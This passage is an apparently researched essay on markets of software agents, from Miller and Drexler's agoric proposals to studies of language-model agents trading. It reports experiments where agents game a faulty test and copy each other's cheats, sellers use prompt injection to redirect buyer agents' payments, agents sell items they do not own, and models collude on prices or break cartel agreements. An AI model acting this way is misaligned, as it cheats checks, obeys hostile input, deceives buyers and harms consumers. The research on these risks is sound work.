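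Animals can take food by force, so evolution favours better weapons and better defences, which Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor". This arms race wastes resources. Trees, for example, grow tall trunks to avoid each other's shade, although low moss or grass could collect the light using fewer resources.

In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, no one can take anything by force, so a program has to offer something in exchange for what it needs. They expected the stable strategy to be "productive and wary", which means selling something useful and checking what you buy. Sellers compete by trying to serve customers better. Trademarks help customers recognise a seller that has treated them well. In nature, nothing protects such identifying marks, so harmless flies can copy the stripes of wasps.

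### How parasites arose in EURISKO

Miller and Drexler also describe parasites that evolved inside a program. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early AI system, explored subjects such as war games and chip design using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics created new ones or rated how interesting others were. EURISKO gave more processor time to heuristics with higher ratings.

In one run, a heuristic reached the maximum score by falsely listing itself as a creator of every heuristic that others judged interesting. Lenat reduced such problems by adjusting the heuristics by hand and placing some on a protected level that the others couldn't change.

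Miller and Drexler objected that this solves the problem only if all the judges are on the protected level, where they can no longer adapt. A ban on self-reward wouldn't be enough either, because heuristics could reward each other. A heuristic that a judge scored highly could pass some of its resources back to that judge, increasing the judge's influence.

EURISKO's judges could create claims on the processor by assigning scores. Under such a system, two heuristics that do nothing but reward each other can both rise to the top. Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the scores with money that heuristics could spend or transfer but not create. The two heuristics would then have to pay for processor time and would go bankrupt, like the loop of unused programs that paid each other retainers.

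To survive, such a group needs money from outside, which ultimately comes from the people who use the system. This requirement removes parasites that live by rewarding themselves, but a useless program can still survive by fooling its customers. Miller and Drexler recognised that the programs that prosper will be those that meet the outside funders' criteria. If a funder pays for any program that passes a test, a program that has learned only to pass the test will prosper too.

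### How convincing is the comparison?

Miller and Drexler find less predation in markets than in nature partly because their idealised market excludes force by definition. Real human markets are a fairer comparison because they include crime, but the evidence offered about them is thin. Miller and Drexler point out that ecology textbooks show webs of predators and prey, while economics textbooks show webs of trade. They described many of their conclusions as hypotheses to be tested by running computational markets and opening them to outsiders, and their market-based EURISKO was only a proposal.

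A population that plays tit for tat can also become vulnerable to con men again. Once the con men are gone, tit-for-tat players and suckers both score 600, so rewards don't favour either. The mix can then drift by chance, like the strategy mix in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations. If suckers come to make up about half of the population, a few con men can again earn more than anyone else.

Wary buyers have a similar problem because checking costs money. Suppose a service is worth 15 units and costs 10, and a buyer can spend 1 unit to check it before paying. If every seller is honest, a trusting buyer gains 5 and a wary one gains 4. If a fraction *q* of sellers deliver nothing, a trusting buyer gains 5 − 15*q* on average and a wary one 4 − 5*q*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than 10% of sellers are cheats. When fraud falls below that level, buyers have a reason to stop checking,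 and fraud can grow again.

If checking cost only 0.1 units, it would be worthwhile whenever more than 1% of sellers were cheats. Cheap checking can therefore keep fraud low, but Miller and Drexler's claim that wary buyers would drive out fraudulent sellers is too strong.

### Reputations and bonds

Buyers can save money by sharing what they learn about sellers. *Markets and Computation* distinguishes systems that help buyers avoid sellers with bad records from those that help them find sellers with good ones. A bad record has little effect if a cheat can start again under a new name, which is very easy for a program. A seller with a good record has reason to keep its name, and digital signatures stop other programs from claiming that record.

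Suppose a seller's good reputation lets it charge 2 units more per sale than an unknown seller, and it expects to make another 50 sales. Losing that reputation would cost it 100 units, so it would lose money by cheating a customer out of 60 but could still profit by cheating one out of 150. If it plans to leave the market tomorrow, its reputation is worth almost nothing to it, and programs in an open system can leave at any time.

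A new seller has no record, but it can post a bond, a sum of money that it loses if it is proved to have cheated. Suppose it could gain 10 units by cheating a customer, and the customer could prove it 40% of the time. The bond must then be more than 25 units to deter cheating, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. If the seller could cheat ten customers at once, the bond would have to be ten times as large. Buyer and seller must also trust the third parties that hold the bond and settle disputes.

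*Markets and Computation* suggests that reputation services could test sellers by posing as ordinary customers, as restaurant critics do. Ordinary customers would have a reason to pose as critics, so a seller could never be sure which it was serving and would do best to serve them all well. This works only when the tester can judge the quality of the service.

### One owner posing as many agents

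A digital signature can show that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different owners. One owner can therefore run a thousand agents, each with its own valid key, and present them as belonging to different owners. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

How much damage cheats can do depends on whether the market allocates votes and resources by number of programs or by money. Miller and Drexler warned that a rule of "one object, one vote" would immediately produce vast numbers of programs created only to vote. Equal-share scheduling has the same weakness. An auction for processor time allocates it by money, so an owner can't get more time just by dividing a budget among a thousand bidders.

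False identities can still distort an auction. In the earlier second-price example, C raised the price that A paid by bidding more than the hour was worth to C. A seller could do the same by secretly entering a false bidder. The seller would risk losing the sale, because a false bid above A's would win.

Reputations are easier to fake. An owner can have some of its agents buy from another of its agents and praise the service. The payments all return to the owner, so the fake sales cost only the market's fees. At 0.1 units per sale, 100 fake sales cost 10 units, however high the stated price. Conserved money therefore doesn't prevent this trick unless each fake sale costs the owner enough to deter it.

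Bonds protect better if every agent has to post its own, since a thousand identities then require a thousand bonds. But honest newcomers also have to tie up money. Drexler and Miller's dividend scheme for shared retainers avoided the problem of multiple identities by basing each client's share on its expected use instead of on the number of clients.

### Free riding among agents with one goal

Selfish owners gain from false identities and fake reviews, but agents can fail to cooperate even when their designer gives them all the same goal. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that limited information can lead such agents to free ride on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed.

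The model by Huberman and Glance described earlier gives a general condition for the problem. If each contribution costs *c* and produces a benefit *b* that *n* agents share equally, the group faces a dilemma when

*b* > *c* > *b*/*n*

Each contribution then helps the group by more than it costs, but the contributor gets back less than it paid.

Ilami and Heydari use a game of this kind with ten language-model agents. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens and chooses how many to contribute. Each contributed token becomes 5 tokens, which are split equally among the ten agents, so the contributor gets back only half a token. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 100 tokens, and if no one contributes, each has 20. An agent that keeps its tokens while the other nine contribute all of theirs ends up with 110.

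In that game, agents have an incentive to free ride. A lack of information alone could have the same effect, even among programs that share a goal. Suppose ten programs are working on one problem, and posting a hint takes a program 1 second but saves each of the ten, including itself, half a second. Each hint then saves the team 5 seconds of work in exchange for 1. But if each program can measure only its own progress, posting a hint looks like a loss of half a second, so none of them posts any.

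A designer could instead reward each program for its effect on the whole team, much as Wolpert and Tumer tried to do. But someone then has to measure that effect, which may require the information the programs lack. Hogg described such problems and presented techniques for mitigating them. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) also includes limits on computing and communication among the influences on cooperation between language-model agents.

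Information matters for catching free riders too. In Huberman and Glance's model, an agent can use its own payoff to work out how many others contributed. Suppose *n* = 10, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and an agent that contributed gains 2 overall. Its share of the benefits must have been 3, so six agents contributed, but it can't tell who the other five were. Tit for tat works between two players because each knows who cheated, whereas an agent that stops contributing to a group in protest punishes contributors along with free riders.

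Accidents make free riders even harder to detect. If one contribution in ten fails by chance, a fully cooperative group of 10 makes 9 successful contributions on average, with a typical variation of about 1. A single free rider lowers the average to 8.1, which looks much like bad luck. In a group of 100, a free rider also lowers the average by 0.9, but the typical variation is 3. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation can't last in groups above a critical size.

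Contracts can correct a conflict of interest if agents can observe each other's contributions, because no one can enforce a contract without knowing who contributed. In the token game, for example, agents could agree that anyone who keeps a token must pay 0.6 tokens to the others. A token would then be worth 0.4 to an agent that kept it and 0.5 to one that contributed it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) tests contracts among learning agents in a public-goods game and in several simulated environments. In one of these environments, agents that eat apples can free ride on others that clear away waste.

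### When secure trades can still be exploited

Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for machines that distrusted each other to exchange money without a bank that both trusted. Blockchains solve this by having many machines keep and check the same ledger. Nobody can spend money from an ordinary account without its owner's digital signature. But whoever assembles a block can choose the order of its transactions, and can profit from that choice.

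Suppose an exchange program that charges no fees holds 1,000 coins and 1,000 tokens. Like many exchanges on Ethereum, it sets its prices so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of tokens stays the same, here 1,000,000. A buyer who pays 100 coins raises the number of coins to 1,100. The exchange must then hold 909.1 tokens, so the buyer gets the other 90.9.

Now suppose an attacker sees the buyer's order before it goes into a block and arranges three trades in this order:

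| Trade | Coins left in the exchange | Tokens left in the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker buys tokens for 100 coins | 1,100 | 909.1 | The attacker gets 90.9 tokens |
| The buyer pays 100 coins | 1,200 | 833.3 | The buyer gets 75.8 tokens |
| The attacker sells its tokens | 1,082 | 924.2 | The attacker gets 118 coins |

The attacker makes a profit of 18 coins, and the buyer gets about 15 fewer tokens than without the attack. Traders call this a sandwich attack. It works because the attacker can see the buyer's order in advance and place trades before and after it. The attacker doesn't forge a signature or break into the exchange, and the exchange's code runs exactly as written.

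The buyer could tell the exchange to cancel the trade if it would yield fewer than 88 tokens. An attacker could then deprive the buyer of at most about 3 tokens. Hiding the order until it had a fixed place in the block would remove more of the risk. That would extend encapsulation from the buyer's money to the buyer's plans, but someone would still have to set the rules for assigning places in the block.

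### How cheating spreads between agents

An automated test can reward a program that meets a funder's criteria without doing the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents see each other cheat on such a test. His 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, but no prices or trade.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the automatic check had accepted or rejected it.

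Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

Seeing a successful cheat had a larger effect. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

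| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so which models cheat least may depend on the task.

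Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. With a note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated. Agents seem to infer from acceptance that cheating is allowed, and they learn how to do it from the code.

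Vaid also put single cheats into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, with none of it marked as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single cheat doesn't always lead others to cheat.

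Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams whose record showed one cheat not marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and mostly one model, so they can't show how common such cheating is in practice. They show that it can spread without any break-in. Each agent worked in its own private copy of the task and learned how to cheat from a record it was supposed to read. Vaid suggests checking code against hidden tests before accepting it. He didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

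### Why theft is easier to prevent than fraud

Miller and Drexler explained why secure foundations can stop theft but not fraud. A computer system can block access to a program's contents without interpreting them. To prevent fraud, it would have to interpret every promise programs make to each other and check whether they kept it.

Secure foundations can prevent forged money and stolen names, and can stop programs from gaining processor time by copying themselves, because the system only has to check signatures, balances and ownership. These checks can't show whether a map is accurate, whether two agents have the same owner, or whether code that passes a test solves the problem.

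Miller and Drexler also left monopolies, economy-wide booms and slumps, and public goods unsolved. They suggested building markets without special protection against monopolies and slumps, then watching what happened. They were less worried about public goods, because they thought programs could buy processor time, memory and communication without affecting others, and they knew of no strong example of a public-goods problem in computing.

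Vaid's warnings look like an example of this. An honest agent that posts a warning helps every teammate that reads it, but in a market it would have to spend its own processor time posting it. It could sell the warning privately, as a reputation service might, but agents that didn't buy it could still copy the cheat and pass it on.

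## How do markets behave when the traders are AI language-model agents?

The trading programs that Miller and Drexler described in 1988 would have exchanged bids, payments and requests in fixed formats. A language-model agent is an AI system built on a large language model that acts through tools, messages and payments. It can bargain and take its owner's instructions in ordinary sentences, so it can trade goods that no one has standardised, such as a used bicycle that needs a new latch.

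Using ordinary language also exposes agents to manipulation. Encapsulation stops other programs from altering an agent's contents, but the agent still has to read what other traders write, and a false claim or disguised command there can change what it does.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. Software selected agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and no human could step in once trading began. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

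The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the deals at about 4, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. In earlier markets for computer time, users had struggled to put values on what they needed and enter them in a bidding form. A short conversation seems to have been enough for household goods, though one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

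Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The table shows Opus's estimated advantage over Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

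| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The stronger model gained its owner about a fifth of the $12 median price on each deal. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

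Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

### Did people notice that they had a weaker agent?

Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets without telling them which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

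Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. They may have had a preference too slight to detect in such a small group. The fairness ratings are better evidence, but a buyer who pays $14 for something a better agent could have got for $12 may still think the deal is fair.

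Miller and Drexler expected competition to weed out bad advisers among the business agents they proposed, but an owner who can't recognise a bad adviser has no reason to replace it. A service that tested agents on the same trades could show owners which ones perform worse.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that stronger models can also increase the total value of a deal in simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible value. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. With losses from delay included, the agents achieved only 66.2% of the possible value, while ideal bargainers achieved 96.4%.

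### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In Project Deal, colleagues traded with each other and had little reason to cheat. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied a more commercial setting, simulating up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent would search for restaurants, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one. A second version used building contractors instead of restaurants.

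The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal usually costs $10, a customer who finds the right restaurant and pays $9 gains $11. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $9, even if the food is right.

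When the system gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. Results were worse with an ordinary text search. But the leading commercial models had learned useful information by asking questions, and they still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing its amenities.

Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but didn't do better.

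### Why speed beat quality

The agents strongly preferred the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the advantage was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. The order of the search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

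This preference may help explain why more search results did harm. Suppose an agent contacts ten restaurants, only three of which suit its customer, and takes the first offer. If all ten charge $9 and are equally likely to answer first, the customer has a 30% chance of gaining $11 and a 70% chance of losing $9, an average loss of $3. If the agent contacted only the three suitable restaurants, the customer would gain $11 every time.

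Businesses with such customers have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food or lower their prices. A marketplace could reduce this incentive by collecting offers until a deadline and presenting them together. The agents might then favour the first offer listed, but a random order would at least spread that advantage evenly.

Later studies of AI shoppers treat order effects as a basic problem. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, interprets a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards the first option. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where agents traded through standing bids and offers, the first offer influenced traders on both sides of the market. These studies suggest that the problem persisted beyond the models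 of 2025, but none repeats the Microsoft experiment, so they can't show whether the advantage of replying first has shrunk.

### Can a seller talk an agent into a bad purchase?

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented thousands of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct method was prompt injection. The seller disguises a command to the buyer's agent as an instruction from the system. One version told agents always to choose a particular restaurant. A stronger version declared an emergency and told agents not to contact the restaurant's competitors.

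| Customer's model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false awards and reviews | Often redirected all payments |

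Another model, Qwen3-14B, gave manipulators little money, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

Capability security would limit the loss from prompt injection to the money the agent can access, but the system can't distinguish a payment the agent made because of a good menu from one it made because of a false command.

### Selling the same item twice

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer-running markets. The researchers simulated three second-hand marketplaces, each with 100 agents that bought, sold and rated one another for 30 days. One market ran entirely on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then copied each market and had one of five models control 20 of its agents for another week. Those agents had ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders.

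Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and all did so more often when they faced deadlines. In 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed sales, both sides confirmed the sale as complete although the item was unavailable or its condition had been overstated. When sellers were told to exploit others, this share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Their average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling items they had never owned.

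The simulated platform let sellers advertise items they didn't own, and it didn't reserve an item when the seller accepted an offer. Wang and colleagues designed it this way because people in many real marketplaces arrange sales by message. The secure foundations that Miller and Drexler wanted would prevent both problems in a market for processor time, because the system records who owns each time slice and can transfer it at the moment of sale. But when the item is a used phone, someone has to keep the ownership record accurate and check the phone's condition.

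### Price wars among simple programs

Software sellers can also harm buyers by charging too much, but the first worry about automated pricing was that prices would never settle. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter checked two, and half compared all five. The maximum prices buyers would pay were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

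In one test, each seller repeatedly chose the price that would earn it the most if its rivals' prices stayed the same. Usually that meant charging slightly less than the cheapest rival. The cheapest seller attracts all the buyers who compare every price (50% of all buyers), two fifths of those who check two (10%), and one fifth of those who check one (5%), for a total of 65%. At a price *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* of these buyers are willing to buy, so the seller's profit per buyer in the market is 0.65 × *p*(1 − *p*).

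A seller can also give up on comparison shoppers and charge 0.5, the best price for a monopolist. It then keeps only its captive buyers, 5% of the market. Half of them will pay 0.5, so it earns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. Undercutting earns more than this until the price falls to about 0.02. Then one seller raises its price to 0.5, the others raise theirs to just below that, and the price war starts again.

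These cycles resemble the swings in Huberman and Hogg's model, but they can arise without outdated information. The sellers knew every current price but failed to consider that their rivals would respond.

| Rule used by all five sellers | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|
| Choose random prices according to game theory | 0.0129 |
| Choose the best response to rivals' current prices | 0.0337 |
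| Keep moving the price in the same direction until profit falls | 0.0387 |
| Charge 0.5 as a cartel | 0.0500 |

The trial-and-error rule in the third row used the least information and came closest to the cartel's profit. But one seller that switched from it to the best-response rule earned 0.069, while the profit of the other four fell to 0.0225. Each seller therefore had a reason to switch, although all five would earn less if they all did.

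Among best-response sellers, the one that changed its prices most often earned the most. Kephart and colleagues expected an arms race in repricing and calculated that booksellers could send a price-comparison site more than a billion requests a day. They proposed that the site charge for each request, so that sellers would stop requesting prices when fresher ones were no longer worth the fee.

### When foresight ends the price war

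A seller that anticipates retaliation has less reason to undercut. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2000) found that even a little lookahead sharply reduced price wars. Kephart and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much profit each price will bring, both immediately and in later rounds. With two Q-learning sellers, prices never fell below 0.44, and the sellers earned 0.125 and 0.117, compared with 0.089 each for two best-response sellers.

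For buyers, the end of the price war meant permanently high prices. Economists use the term tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement. A simple condition shows when it can last. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. One of them can earn 16 in a single round by undercutting the other, but both then earn only 6 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

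10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. A seller that cares only about this round has δ = 0 and undercuts. The threat also works only if a seller can tell that its rival has cheated.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs could learn to collude on prices without communicating. Sceptics doubted that this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

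### Do language models collude without being told to?

A language model doesn't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms. The agents saw each other's past prices and their own sales, but couldn't exchange messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they match prices or punish a rival. The agents didn't know that a computer was setting the rival's prices.

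The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered and lower when they mentioned that a price cut could increase sales. In their 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

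The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, the researchers rewound an experiment and replaced an agent's notes with notes advising against price wars, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Like the patient sellers in the formula, the agents kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation.

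### How easily do high prices break down?

Real competitors differ more than two copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, mostly using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent was instructed to maximise long-term profit, while a short-sighted one pursued only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
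|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

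Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the formula suggests, but a difference in model size didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. An authority that relied on diversity to keep prices down would therefore need to know which differences weaken collusion. Five sellers were enough to bring prices close to the competitive level within the experiment, but three sellers charged more than two did.

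Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the same kind of agent could charge high or competitive prices depending on how its owner set it up. In their market, two firms sold identical goods and all the customers went to the cheaper one. Agents that chose a price every round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own results and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds moved close to the competitive level.

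To find out which part of the set-up mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a related market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history had the largest effects, although individual runs varied widely. Public prices help buyers compare sellers, and they helped Ygge and Akkermans's offices share cold air, but they can also help sellers avoid competing.

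In one illustrative run, an agent with the full price history competed against a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to sell. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. They split the customers, so the program counted a sale and raised its price again. By round 21, both had reached the highest price allowed, without any agreement between them and without the program having any information that a rival existed.

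Changing the set-up didn't always restore competition. In some mixed markets, one agent posted a high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Prices cycled, as in Kephart's price wars, but stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues also found a program that beat the high-price strategy. It calculated what every possible price would have earned, stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices, and took 71% of the profit over all 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price and both sellers' prices fell.

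The pricing experiments use a fixed set of two to five sellers, so high profits cannot attract new competitors. Evidence from real markets is less direct. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

### Agents that agree on prices openly

Language models can also make explicit agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business simulations, let three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all runs, compared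 with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier contest in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

The agents that Fish and colleagues studied left only prices and private notes, so an investigator would find no email proposing a minimum price. Their arrangements may also last longer than explicit agreements, because a seller that matches its rival's last price doesn't have to rely on a promise.

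### What do agents buy today?

Companies have announced far more agent commerce than anyone has measured. Bansal and colleagues list several new standards, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an agent present a signed record of what its owner has authorised. More than 60 organisations, among them Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop it. Their involvement shows that many companies expect agents to make payments, but it doesn't measure how many payments agents already make.

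The largest public count of payments by AI agents covers x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. With x402, when an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's digital wallet signs the payment, and the agent gets access without opening an account.

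FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives further figures from the Chainalysis report. Including other blockchains, x402 had handled more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million. About 87% were for 10 cents or less. The largest category was AI model use, followed by data and search services.

The average payment was therefore about 30 cents. If the 87% figure holds for all the blockchains, the small payments came to at most about $14 million, so the other 13% of payments made up roughly 70% of the money. The number of payments is also a poor guide to the number of customers, because one agent can make thousands of purchases in a day. And a blockchain can't show whether a buyer and seller have the same owner.

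Other observed trade is smaller or has people on one side. By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines with total sales of over $14,000 to more than 500 people, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Ordinary automated pricing is much more common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence from 2016 that it was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, where much of the competition is between programs.

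### Which early predictions can these markets test?

x402 is close to the trade that Miller and Drexler imagined, in which programs pay each other small sums for processing and information. They had expected the cost of each transaction to rule out very small trades. FintecDaily puts the cost of settling a payment on Base at less than a cent, whereas the fee for a 3-cent card payment could exceed the payment itself. Cheaper settlement has made smaller trades worthwhile, as their argument implies. Kephart and colleagues were right that programs would charge one another for data, but their forecast of billions of trading agents within a decade was much too early.

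Drexler and Miller argued for second-price auctions because the rules make honest bidding the best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the same principle in markets that match participants without prices. Rules that make honesty the best strategy worked even better with language-model agents than with people. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as possible and so can reward a false ranking, the agents thoroughly misreported their preferences. These results support the early emphasis on incentives and count against Malone's hope that programmers could simply build agents that don't behave opportunistically.

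Miller and Drexler's expectation that competition would keep prices close to costs has weaker support. It held with five patient sellers and in some of the set-ups that hid rivals' prices, but failed in many of the markets with two or three sellers. How far it holds in an open market depends on whether high profits attract new sellers, and these experiments didn't allow new sellers to enter.

Their prediction that reputation would reward productive and wary traders also needs a longer test. The agents in Microsoft's marketplace didn't learn from earlier purchases, and Wang and colleagues followed theirs for only 37 simulated days. Trade between strangers depends on each treating the other as a long-lived equal with its own goals. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, reports that agents still have trouble doing this.

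Huberman and Hogg's predictions about large populations remain mostly untested in these markets. The biggest simulation had 400 agents, most of which dealt with only a few others. Copies of one model can crowd onto the same server, but nobody has measured whether thousands of them would make a market's prices swing. The payment networks may already have enough traffic for such a test, but their public records show when agents paid and how much, not how old the agents' information was or what else they could have bought.

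## If no one controls the agents, must they regulate themselves?

The argument for self-regulation is that software agents are too numerous and too fast for anyone to direct, and that no authority has the right to direct them all because they belong to different owners. On this argument, any order among them must come from their own interactions.

Open systems mostly lack central control over their agents. Huberman observed that growing networks "seldom offer centralized scheduling and resource allocation", and nobody can approve each decision of an agent that makes thousands in a moment. But this doesn't mean the agents must regulate themselves, because an authority that can't direct them may still be able to set rules for them.

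### Rules without orders

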